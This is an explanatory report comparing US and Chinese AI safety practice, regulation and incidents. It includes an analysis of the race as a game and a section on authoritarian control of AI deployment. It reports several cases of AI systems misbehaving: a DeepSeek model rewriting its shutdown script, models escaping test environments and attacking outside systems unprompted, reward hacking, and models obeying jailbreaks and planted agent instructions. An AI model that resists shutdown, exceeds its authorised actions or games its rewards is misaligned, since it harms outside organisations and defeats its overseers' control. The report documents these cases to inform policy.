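A state newspaper's choice of experts is better evidence of the official message than of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But the suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants both to slow AI development and to keep China behind. A democracy in second place might object to the same offer.

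### When each country would rather slow down

A simple game with invented numbers shows how the size of the gap can matter more than the type of government. For each country that races, both countries lose 3 points, because racing adds to the danger that an AI escapes control and harms people anywhere. If only one country races, it also gains 5 points in wealth and power, and the other loses 5.

| | China slows | China races |
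|---|---|---|
| US slows | US 0, China 0 | US −8, China +2 |
| US races | US +2, China −8 | US −6, China −6 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China slows, the United States gains 2 points by racing and 0 by slowing. If China races, the United States loses 6 points by racing and 8 by slowing. The same is true of China, so both race and lose 6 points each, although both would have scored 0 if they had slowed down together.

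A country prefers restraint when the danger racing would add for it outweighs the position it would gain. For a country with a large lead, that gain may be small. Suppose the United States would lose only 1 point of position by slowing down alone, because it would stay ahead, and would gain only 1 by racing alone. Counting the danger as well, it would lose 4 points if it slowed down while China raced, but 6 if both raced. It would also do better to slow down if China did. A large enough lead therefore makes restraint the better choice for the leading country even without an agreement.

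China would race because it could still gain 5 points by catching up. It would prefer restraint if it could gain less than 3 points, perhaps because it lacked the chips to take advantage of an American slowdown. Either country would also slow down if its leaders thought the danger from their own racing amounted to a loss of more than 5 points.

Regime type can still matter, because it affects whose losses a leader counts, as selectorate theory suggests.

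Oscar Delaney, a researcher who favours an American lead, considers one possible benefit of China being ahead. He thinks the Chinese state would probably have brought the country's developers under central control by then, so they might race one another less and have more time for safety work. But because the United States leads now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries might then race recklessly. A large American lead would let the United States slow down at the crucial moment, although Delaney is not sure that it would.

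He considers the benefit of central control fairly weak, and China does not have such control today. Chinese laboratories compete for users with low prices and publish details of their models, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China. His worry about a narrow lead is more persuasive, but it also applies to a narrow American lead.

### What the two governments have agreed

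In the game, both countries gain if they can agree to slow down together and check that the other is doing so. Their talks have not gone nearly that far. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the countries' first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. Two weeks after his comments on the calls to slow down, Guo welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" (Yeni Şafak, *China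 calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since. United Daily News reported that the next session would be on 27 November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it took place.

According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, China and the United States would discuss which risks count as major and which incidents each must report, and how quickly. They would also discuss giving other countries a say. Bessent expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither article mentions limiting the pace of development.

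An incident channel between the two governments could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure by itself, American officials would need a way to convince Chinese officials that it was not a deliberate attack. But the channel will work only if both sides agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the summit, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

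Chan told reporters that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve these talks. That fits the view that a country that is ahead can risk cooperating, but Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### If the two countries exchanged places

The table gives a best guess at what would happen to five current policies if China were seven months ahead and had 16 times as much computing power, but each country kept its present form of government.

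| Policy today | If China led |
|---|---|
| The United States limits chip exports to China | China would probably limit exports to the United States, which would protest |
| Leading American companies keep their models closed, while Chinese ones publish theirs | Chinese companies would have more to protect, and American ones more reason to publish |
| American executives call for slower development and a lasting American lead | Americans would probably treat the same call from China as containment |
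| China tests what chatbots say about politics | Little change |
| California makes large developers report catastrophic risks | The law might survive, but companies would have a stronger argument against it |

The guess about exports has some support, since China has already drafted controls on the parameters of its largest models. The prediction about political tests is the safest, because Chinese officials kept those tests even when they thought they were behind and softened their other rules. A country's place in the race seems to matter most for policies on chips, openness and speed, while its type of government seems to matter more for political speech.

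The United States led the AI race under both Biden and Trump, but Biden required developers to report their safety tests and Trump ended the requirement. The change of president explains this better than the country's place in the race, which was nearly the same. The European Union also fits poorly with the idea that followers cannot risk strict rules. It has far fewer leading developers than the United States or China, but it passed a broad AI law before either of them. Having less of an industry to protect may have made that easier, so a distant follower may act differently from one that is seven months behind.

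## How cautiously Chinese and American developers behave

American developers disclose more than Chinese ones about how their models could cause a catastrophe, and in 2026 two American developers halted some of their training. No Chinese developer appears to have announced a similar halt. But Chinese companies reveal so little that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company skipped a safety test or kept the result private. American companies also had the most dangerous models first, so they had to decide sooner whether to hold them back.

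### Safety frameworks and other promises

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before any American law required them. By mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks too, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (Z.ai) had none, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks.

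In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, instead signed joint safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and study the dangers of advanced AI. A Carnegie Endowment analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki describes the commitments' wording as similar to that of Western companies. One reviewer for the index dismissed such commitments as generic.

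Zhipu had also signed an international pledge at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). The signatories agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks. Two years later, neither Zhipu nor the French company Mistral, another signatory, had done so.

Stated concerns are a poor guide to conduct. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 Chinese and American policy and company documents, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. If both sides name much the same risks, any difference in caution has to show in what they do about them.

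American developers have also weakened their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the third version of its framework, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, according to the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that this voluntary system began to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

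DeepSeek moved the other way on 3 December 2026, when it published a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger it sorts an unreleased model into one of three tiers, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* explains:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish its weights after a safety assessment.
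- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the frontier. DeepSeek must analyse and reduce the risks, and an ethics committee must approve publication.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the frontier. The committee may approve publication only if a written assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety.

These tiers compare a model with its rivals instead of measuring the danger directly. Suppose another company published a model that gave real help with a biological weapon. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model could still be dangerous, but it would fall into the lowest tier. DeepSeek could fairly argue that this single release adds little risk when a more dangerous model is already available, but if every developer reasons this way, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

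American frameworks have a similar weakness. The index's reviewers complained that developers can relax their rules if competitors are less strict. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its safety advisers. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, from teams including product and operations, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

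### Grades for nine companies

The summer 2026 index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey. Seven independent experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows each company's overall score and its results for four of the six areas. In the overall score, an A is worth 4 points.

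| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | D |
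| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average about 1.8 points on the Future of Life Institute's index, and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. But the index favours companies that publish. An unpublished test scores almost nothing, and a company that says little about its governance looks much like one that has none. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily separate poor transparency from poor practice. Only one of the three Chinese companies, Zhipu, answered its survey.

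The "current harms" grades depend less on what companies publish, because they draw on reported incidents and tests that outsiders can run. When the letter grades are converted to points, the American companies average about 1.5 and the Chinese ones about 1.4, so the gap nearly disappears. Zhipu and Alibaba both score higher than Meta and xAI. These grades are also imperfect, since they include lawsuits and military contracts, and companies with more users have more chances to harm someone. Still, they suggest that much of the overall gap comes from tests and plans that the Chinese companies either lack or do not publish.

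The staff tried to limit bias by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected that regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. One reviewer called leaving safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

Regime type does not easily explain Mistral's last place. The company comes from a democracy with stricter AI law than the United States, yet it scored below all three Chinese companies. It is also smaller than the leading American developers and, like the Chinese companies, publishes model weights. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the index's framework does not suit how it develops models.

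### What Chinese developers test

The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for the specific model in 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

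The method makes the percentage look worse than another method might. A result for a company's main model did not count for its other sizes and versions, so one untested family could add many releases to the total. The count also included 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety and produced no comparable figure for American developers.

It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but the index's reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm.

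Chinese developers vary in how much they disclose about safety. DeepSeek has said in general terms that it runs safety tests and simulated attacks on its models. Digitimes reported that it also completed an evaluation of frontier risks in 2025 but did not publish it. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their makers' intentions, and Zhipu reported some safeguards for models it uses internally. The Tribune reported that Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about British tests of its Kimi K3 model.

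Chinese research bodies fill part of the gap. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed centre, and the research group Concordia AI published a frontier risk framework in July 2025 and have since revised it. The first version uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks society should not tolerate. In the laboratory's own tests that year, no model crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for help with biological and chemical weapons.

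In Concordia AI's latest reported test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Those filters do not come with downloaded weights. DeepSeek's policy, published about a week later, refers to the red lines in the revised Shanghai framework. It also requires the company to test candidates for open-weight release without such filters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

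The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it did not test models itself. Some of its members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory. They test for risks ranging from content that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

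In July 2026 Chinese authorities began building their own AI safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and false answers as examples of the risks the benchmark addresses, which are quite different from weapons or loss of control.

### What government testers found

American government testers have found large differences between the two countries' models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. When run as agents, the DeepSeek models were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow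 planted instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. *DeepSeek has seen global surge despite model risks, US CAISI analysis says* (Whitford, 2025) reports that CAISI also criticised the models for echoing Communist Party messages. An independent repeat of the tests would therefore be useful, but political bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 percentage points on the same kind of request. The age of the results is a bigger limitation, because all three DeepSeek models are now more than a year old.

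A newer comparison supports the same conclusion but doesn't separate the countries. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst when they acted as agents. Chinese developers publish more of their models' weights, so a ranking of all models could make an effect of openness look like an effect of nationality.

American models have also done badly in government tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with the company's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, The Next Web reported in September 2026. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. These rates are not comparable to CAISI's, because CAISI measured obedience to malicious users,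 while the British test measured what models did on their own initiative.

OpenAI did let the institute test the model before its release, which is a sign of caution. Anthropic agreed in October to an outside assessment of its models and practices by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But the index found that almost no company gets an independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers.

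### Holding models back

American companies wait longer before releasing a model, which gives them more time for safety tests. But OpenAI told the index's researchers that outside testers finished testing its model only after the company had used it widely in-house for a time.

Releasing a model's weights is harder to reverse than launching a product, and Chinese companies have long taken more risk in this area than American ones. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

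Chinese practice began to change in the second half of 2026. Before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. In November Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, though in early December it published those of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

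Reducing a model's hacking ability is clearly cautious. Withholding its weights is more ambiguous, because this keeps the model away from attackers but also keeps customers paying for the hosted version. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, thinks the Chinese government increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. If he is right, a company could remove that ability from the public version of a model and keep it in a version for domestic use.

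### Incidents and pauses

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot got past the limits of test environments, and the two American companies' models then broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their cases publicly, although no comprehensive federal rule required it.

Chinese companies reveal much less than American ones. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched their technical papers and found descriptions of agents misusing network access they already had or crashing internal equipment. None described an agent causing an incident in systems outside the company. Since 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

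Even a company that wants to publish its findings may not be able to. Zhipu published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and claimed that they were all already public. The list later disappeared from its website, and Zhipu now plans to send future findings to state databases.

The American developers paused some of their work after their incidents. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI promised to pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, PTI reported. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because in internal tests the model had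 not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters.

刘 reports that OpenAI published another account of its safety measures on 18 November, confirming that it had paused internal training to meet its standards. This may be the September pause rather than a new one.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives safety and security concerns as the reason, and the company says the delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

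Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait suggests how much commercial pressure the company was under, having listed its shares on the stock market that month. METR had recently found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the company may lose more progress in two weeks than it once would have.

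These pauses set developers back, but only slightly. Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven-month lead that American developers have on average, and a company that pauses one kind of training can continue its other research. Anthropic's record also shows that written promises are a poor guide to what a developer will do. In February it gave up its pledge to pause, but nine months later it delayed its next model even though nothing obliged it to.

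### Whether silence means calm or neglect

Chinese and American developers behave differently partly because their models differ in capability. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few trusted organisations in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. A company's quick release of a weaker model does not show that it would release one as capable as Mythos.

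If developers hold back because their models are dangerous, Chinese developers should start doing so when their models become as capable as the American ones that were restricted. Consistent with this, Tencent and Moonshot limited their models' hacking abilities in November, seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. But a single match could be a coincidence, and the companies may have been responding to export controls that the Chinese government proposed in October.

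China's shortage of computing power also matters, because careful tests for dangerous abilities require computing power as well as specialist staff. This may excuse a small start-up for running few tests, but it is a weaker excuse for Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, which had two safety teams but no published framework in mid-2026.

The lack of public reports of problems from Chinese laboratories could mean that little has gone wrong, that nobody is looking for problems, or that companies report them only to the state. Colville's research counts against the first possibility. The Chinese papers describe reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The same fault contributed to the OpenAI incident, and Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that it cannot simply be patched. Similar models trained in similar ways should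 produce some similar accidents, although weaker models will do less damage.

Sarah Sun, who directs the non-profit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, told Digitimes that American companies publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. She thinks Chinese companies stay quiet about risks because the authorities are alert to AI's dangers and bad news could shake the market's confidence. If she is right, the two countries' companies may differ more in whether they benefit from disclosing risks than in how much they worry about them.

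### How much of the caution governments caused

The table gives a rough judgement of the government's part in each case, based mainly on timing and on whether officials gave an order.

| Act of restraint | Government's likely part |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies delay chatbots, 2023 | Nearly all |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5, June 2026 | Nearly all |
| OpenAI limits early access to GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Large |
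| Zhipu reviews GLM-5.3 before release, August 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Small at first |
| Tencent and Moonshot reduce hacking abilities, November 2026 | Probably large |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | Small |
| DeepSeek publishes its risk policy, December 2026 | Unclear |

The US government can stop a launch without an AI safety law, as it did with Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Within days of the model's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it under export controls, citing national security. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Officials then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while they assessed it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). The government was concerned about hacking in both cases, and neither action slowed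 training.

Officials had less influence on the American training pauses. OpenAI first paused training after the company itself discovered what its agents had done. Investigations and lawsuits may have made later pauses more attractive, and American laws probably encouraged companies to publish fuller frameworks as deadlines approached. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already written frameworks before those laws existed, and no rule required Anthropic to delay its next model.

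The government's influence is easier to see in China, where Tencent and Moonshot limited their models within weeks of the export controls proposed in October, which would ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. The companies' own concern may also have contributed, since Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned that models would soon be able to do real harm. The proposal cannot have caused Zhipu's review in August, but other official warnings might have.

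DeepSeek's policy could reflect the same pressure, because a model in its top tier is the kind that China might stop it from exporting. But European law may also have influenced the policy. It uses "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, and its four risk areas closely match those in the EU's code of practice for developers of such models. European regulators had gained the power to fine these developers four months earlier. DeepSeek has not publicly said that it was responding to European law, but a Chinese company that wants European users has good reason to follow rules written by elected governments.

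## Whether authoritarian control makes AI deployment more stable

Chinese officials have stopped or delayed several AI products since 2023, sometimes to protect the public. But democratic regulators have acted about as quickly in similar cases, and rulers who punish bad news often learn of dangers late. Authoritarian control therefore seems more useful against faults that everyone can see, such as a driverless car stuck in traffic, than against faults that somebody has a reason to hide.

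The argument that control brings stability has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The state can see which AI systems people are using and how those systems behave.
2. It can stop a dangerous system at once.
3. It will use that power against dangers to the public as well as threats to its own rule.
4. Its policy will last, because no election can reverse it.
5. So AI in public use will cause less sudden harm and disorder, with fewer abrupt changes of policy.

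The second and fourth premises partly conflict, because a government that can stop any product overnight can also disrupt the work of people who rely on that product.

### AI products that officials stopped

In 2023, Chinese companies held back public chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. The Tribune treated this as evidence that China can delay deployment when officials think governance has not caught up. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later. The regulator probably did not cause all of that delay, because Baidu's chatbot was not ready for the public in March and the CAC did not publish its draft until 11 April. The rules mainly concerned the content chatbots produce, so the delay is also weak evidence about how officials would handle a model that could cause physical harm.

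The best example of a halt for public safety involves robotaxis. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's driverless cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck in fast-moving traffic, but Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) reports no accidents or injuries. In April regulators told cities to review their robotaxi services and stopped issuing new licences, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, so companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan also stopped, while its rivals kept operating elsewhere.

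The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that the review ended in late June and that officials had begun issuing permits again by 23 July. Officials had accepted a delay of about three months after an outage that hurt nobody, in an industry where China is competing with the United States. This was caution unrelated to political speech. But neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by then, so foreign operators could not check their own cars for the same fault.

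Chinese officials knew less about what was in use when they restricted OpenClaw in March 2026. OpenClaw, an AI agent created by an Austrian programmer, can clear a user's inbox or check in for a flight, but it needs broad access to private data. State banks, state companies and government agencies received notices that banned it from office computers or required approval first, according to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. Some notices told staff to report whether they had already installed it, which suggests that the state could not see everything in use.

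At the same time, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for applications built on OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China said Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies extraordinarily fast, but people were adopting agents faster than regulators could react.

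In July 2026, new rules led ByteDance to stop letting people create their own AI characters on Doubao, a chatbot with more than 300 million monthly users. Alibaba also removed this popular feature from Qwen, and Tencent had removed it from Yuanbao in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. The rules, which the CAC issued in April, ban chatbots from provoking extreme emotions in minors or encouraging unhealthy dependence, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

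*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that some users objected to losing companions they had talked to for a long time, and that Doubao planned to permanently delete their data on 15 October. It quotes an internet analyst who thought the companies were also cutting a business with limited commercial prospects. The rules may well protect children, but the shutdown was the kind of abrupt change that stable deployment is supposed to avoid.

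Regulators in democracies have halted or restricted AI products too, as the table shows.

| Product | Place | Start | Main reason given | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots | China | Spring 2023 | Rules not finished | Months |
| ChatGPT | Italy | March 2023 | Privacy, no age checks | About four weeks |
| Cruise robotaxis | California | October 2023 | Safety, withheld crash footage | Driverless service never returned |
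| New robotaxi licences | China | Late 2024 | Anger over taxi drivers' jobs | Several months |
| OpenClaw on state office computers | China | March 2026 | Data security | No end announced |
| New robotaxi licences | China | April 2026 | Wuhan outage | About three months |
| Custom AI characters | China | July 2026 | Emotional dependence, harm to minors | No end announced |
| DeepSeek on civilian federal systems | United States | October 2026 | Data could reach China | No end announced |
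| Waymo robotaxis on freeways | California | November 2026 | Cars entering construction zones | Not yet known |

The cases are too few and too well known to be a fair sample, but they show no obvious Chinese advantage in speed. California suspended Cruise 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and China froze licences within a month of the Wuhan outage. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT before China had published its draft rules. The American restrictions on DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*, 2026) closely resemble the Chinese limits on OpenClaw, since both concern foreign software on government computers.

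China's advantage is that one decision can cover the whole country. Its regulators stopped new robotaxi licences nationwide, while California can restrict Waymo only within the state. Yet Waymo responded to California's restriction by pausing freeway rides in every market, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). California's regulator had called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", and a company that ignored such a finding elsewhere would risk lawsuits after a crash.

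### Bad news that rulers do not hear

A government can stop only the dangers it knows about. Political scientists have long argued that dictators are badly informed because subordinates fear punishment for bringing them bad news. Harsher punishment may not solve this problem.

Suppose an official finds a fault in an AI system. Reporting it would mean losing a promotion, which counts as a loss of 1. Hiding it brings no loss unless someone finds out, but then the official loses the job, a loss of 4. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the expected loss from hiding is 0.8, so the official hides the fault. Doubling both punishments doesn't change the choice, because the expected loss would be 1.6 from hiding and 2 from reporting. With the original punishments, raising the chance of discovery to 50 percent would lead the official to report the fault, because the expected loss from hiding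 would rise to 2. Protecting officials who report faults would also lead them to report.

Journalists, courts and opposition politicians make it more likely that someone will discover what local officials hide. The Party's own inspectors can also discover it, but they answer to the same leaders as those officials and cannot easily publish what the leaders want to keep secret.

The problem can get worse over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, sets out a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty than competence. This makes serious mistakes more likely. The model explains how even a rational ruler can end up poorly informed, but it does not measure how often this happens.

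China's handling of SARS fits this account. The first known cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. On 3 April the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. A military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, then told journalists that one military hospital had about 60. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339 and dismissed the minister and the city's mayor.

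Afterwards, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national health officials. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials wanted to control what hospitals reported, and the system failed to give the intended early warning. In January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for warning colleagues about the disease. On 20 January 2020 the government publicly confirmed that the disease was spreading between people, and three days later it closed off Wuhan.

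The lockdown of Wuhan showed how forcefully the Chinese state can act once its leaders decide to. But national officials, as well as frightened subordinates, contributed to the delay. Documents obtained by the Associated Press show that national health officials discussed the danger privately on 14 January, six days before they warned the public.

Soviet secrecy helped cause the Chernobyl nuclear accident and delayed the response. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and tests in Lithuania in 1983 had revealed dangerous faults in the reactor design Chernobyl used. One was that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Nobody had properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. After the explosion on 26 April 1986, officials took about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat. They announced the accident only on 28 April,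 after Swedish monitors detected the radiation.

### How democracies hide bad news

People conceal danger for reasons other than fear of a dictator, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Employees withheld information about it from the American officials who decided how much training pilots needed. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. The US regulator then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but let the planes keep flying. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157.

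China grounded the plane the next day, while the United States, Boeing's home country, waited until 13 March. In this case an authoritarian regulator acted before a democratic one, perhaps partly because China had less to lose from hurting Boeing.

Democratic institutions did better at finding out what had gone wrong. Congress held public hearings, a House committee published a long report with Boeing's internal messages, and prosecutors charged the company. China's regulator had still published no full report three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people. It reportedly said that publication could endanger national security and social stability. The American inquiries helped make later flights safer, but they came after 346 people had died.

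The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan is another counterexample. The plant's owner had admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records, so the public had clear warning that the company was unreliable. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament later called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. The Cruise suspension in California followed an allegation that the company had withheld video of its car dragging the pedestrian.

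People hide faults when they expect to suffer for admitting them. A company that expects to lose customers has much the same motive as an official who expects to lose a promotion. Democracies give more people the freedom to look for faults and publish them, although the motive to hide them remains.

### Whether AI can tell rulers the truth

In *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that a ruler who uses AI to get around lying subordinates can end up even more misinformed. They write that AI can reinforce a regime's own ideology "at the expense of a finer understanding of the real world" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

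Policing software could mislead a ruler about where dissent is concentrated. Suppose two towns have equal amounts of dissent, but police made 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second because they sent more officers to the first. If software assigns officers in proportion to past arrests, and arrests rise in proportion to officers, the split will still be 60 to 40 the next year. Each year the ruler will have more data that seem to confirm that the first town is less loyal.

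The same software would produce the same error in a democracy. But Farrell and colleagues point out that bias is more visible there, so the people it harms can protest and seek redress with some chance of success. In an autocracy, leaders may never learn that the software is wrong.

Technology can also make it harder for officials to lie, as pollution monitors have in China. In a 2022 study, the economists Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu found that reported levels of PM10, a common kind of particle pollution, rose by 35 percent immediately after Chinese cities replaced manual reports with automatic ones. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so officials had probably been understating the problem. Some officials later tried to cheat the new system. In Xi'an, several people went to prison for stuffing cotton into the monitors.

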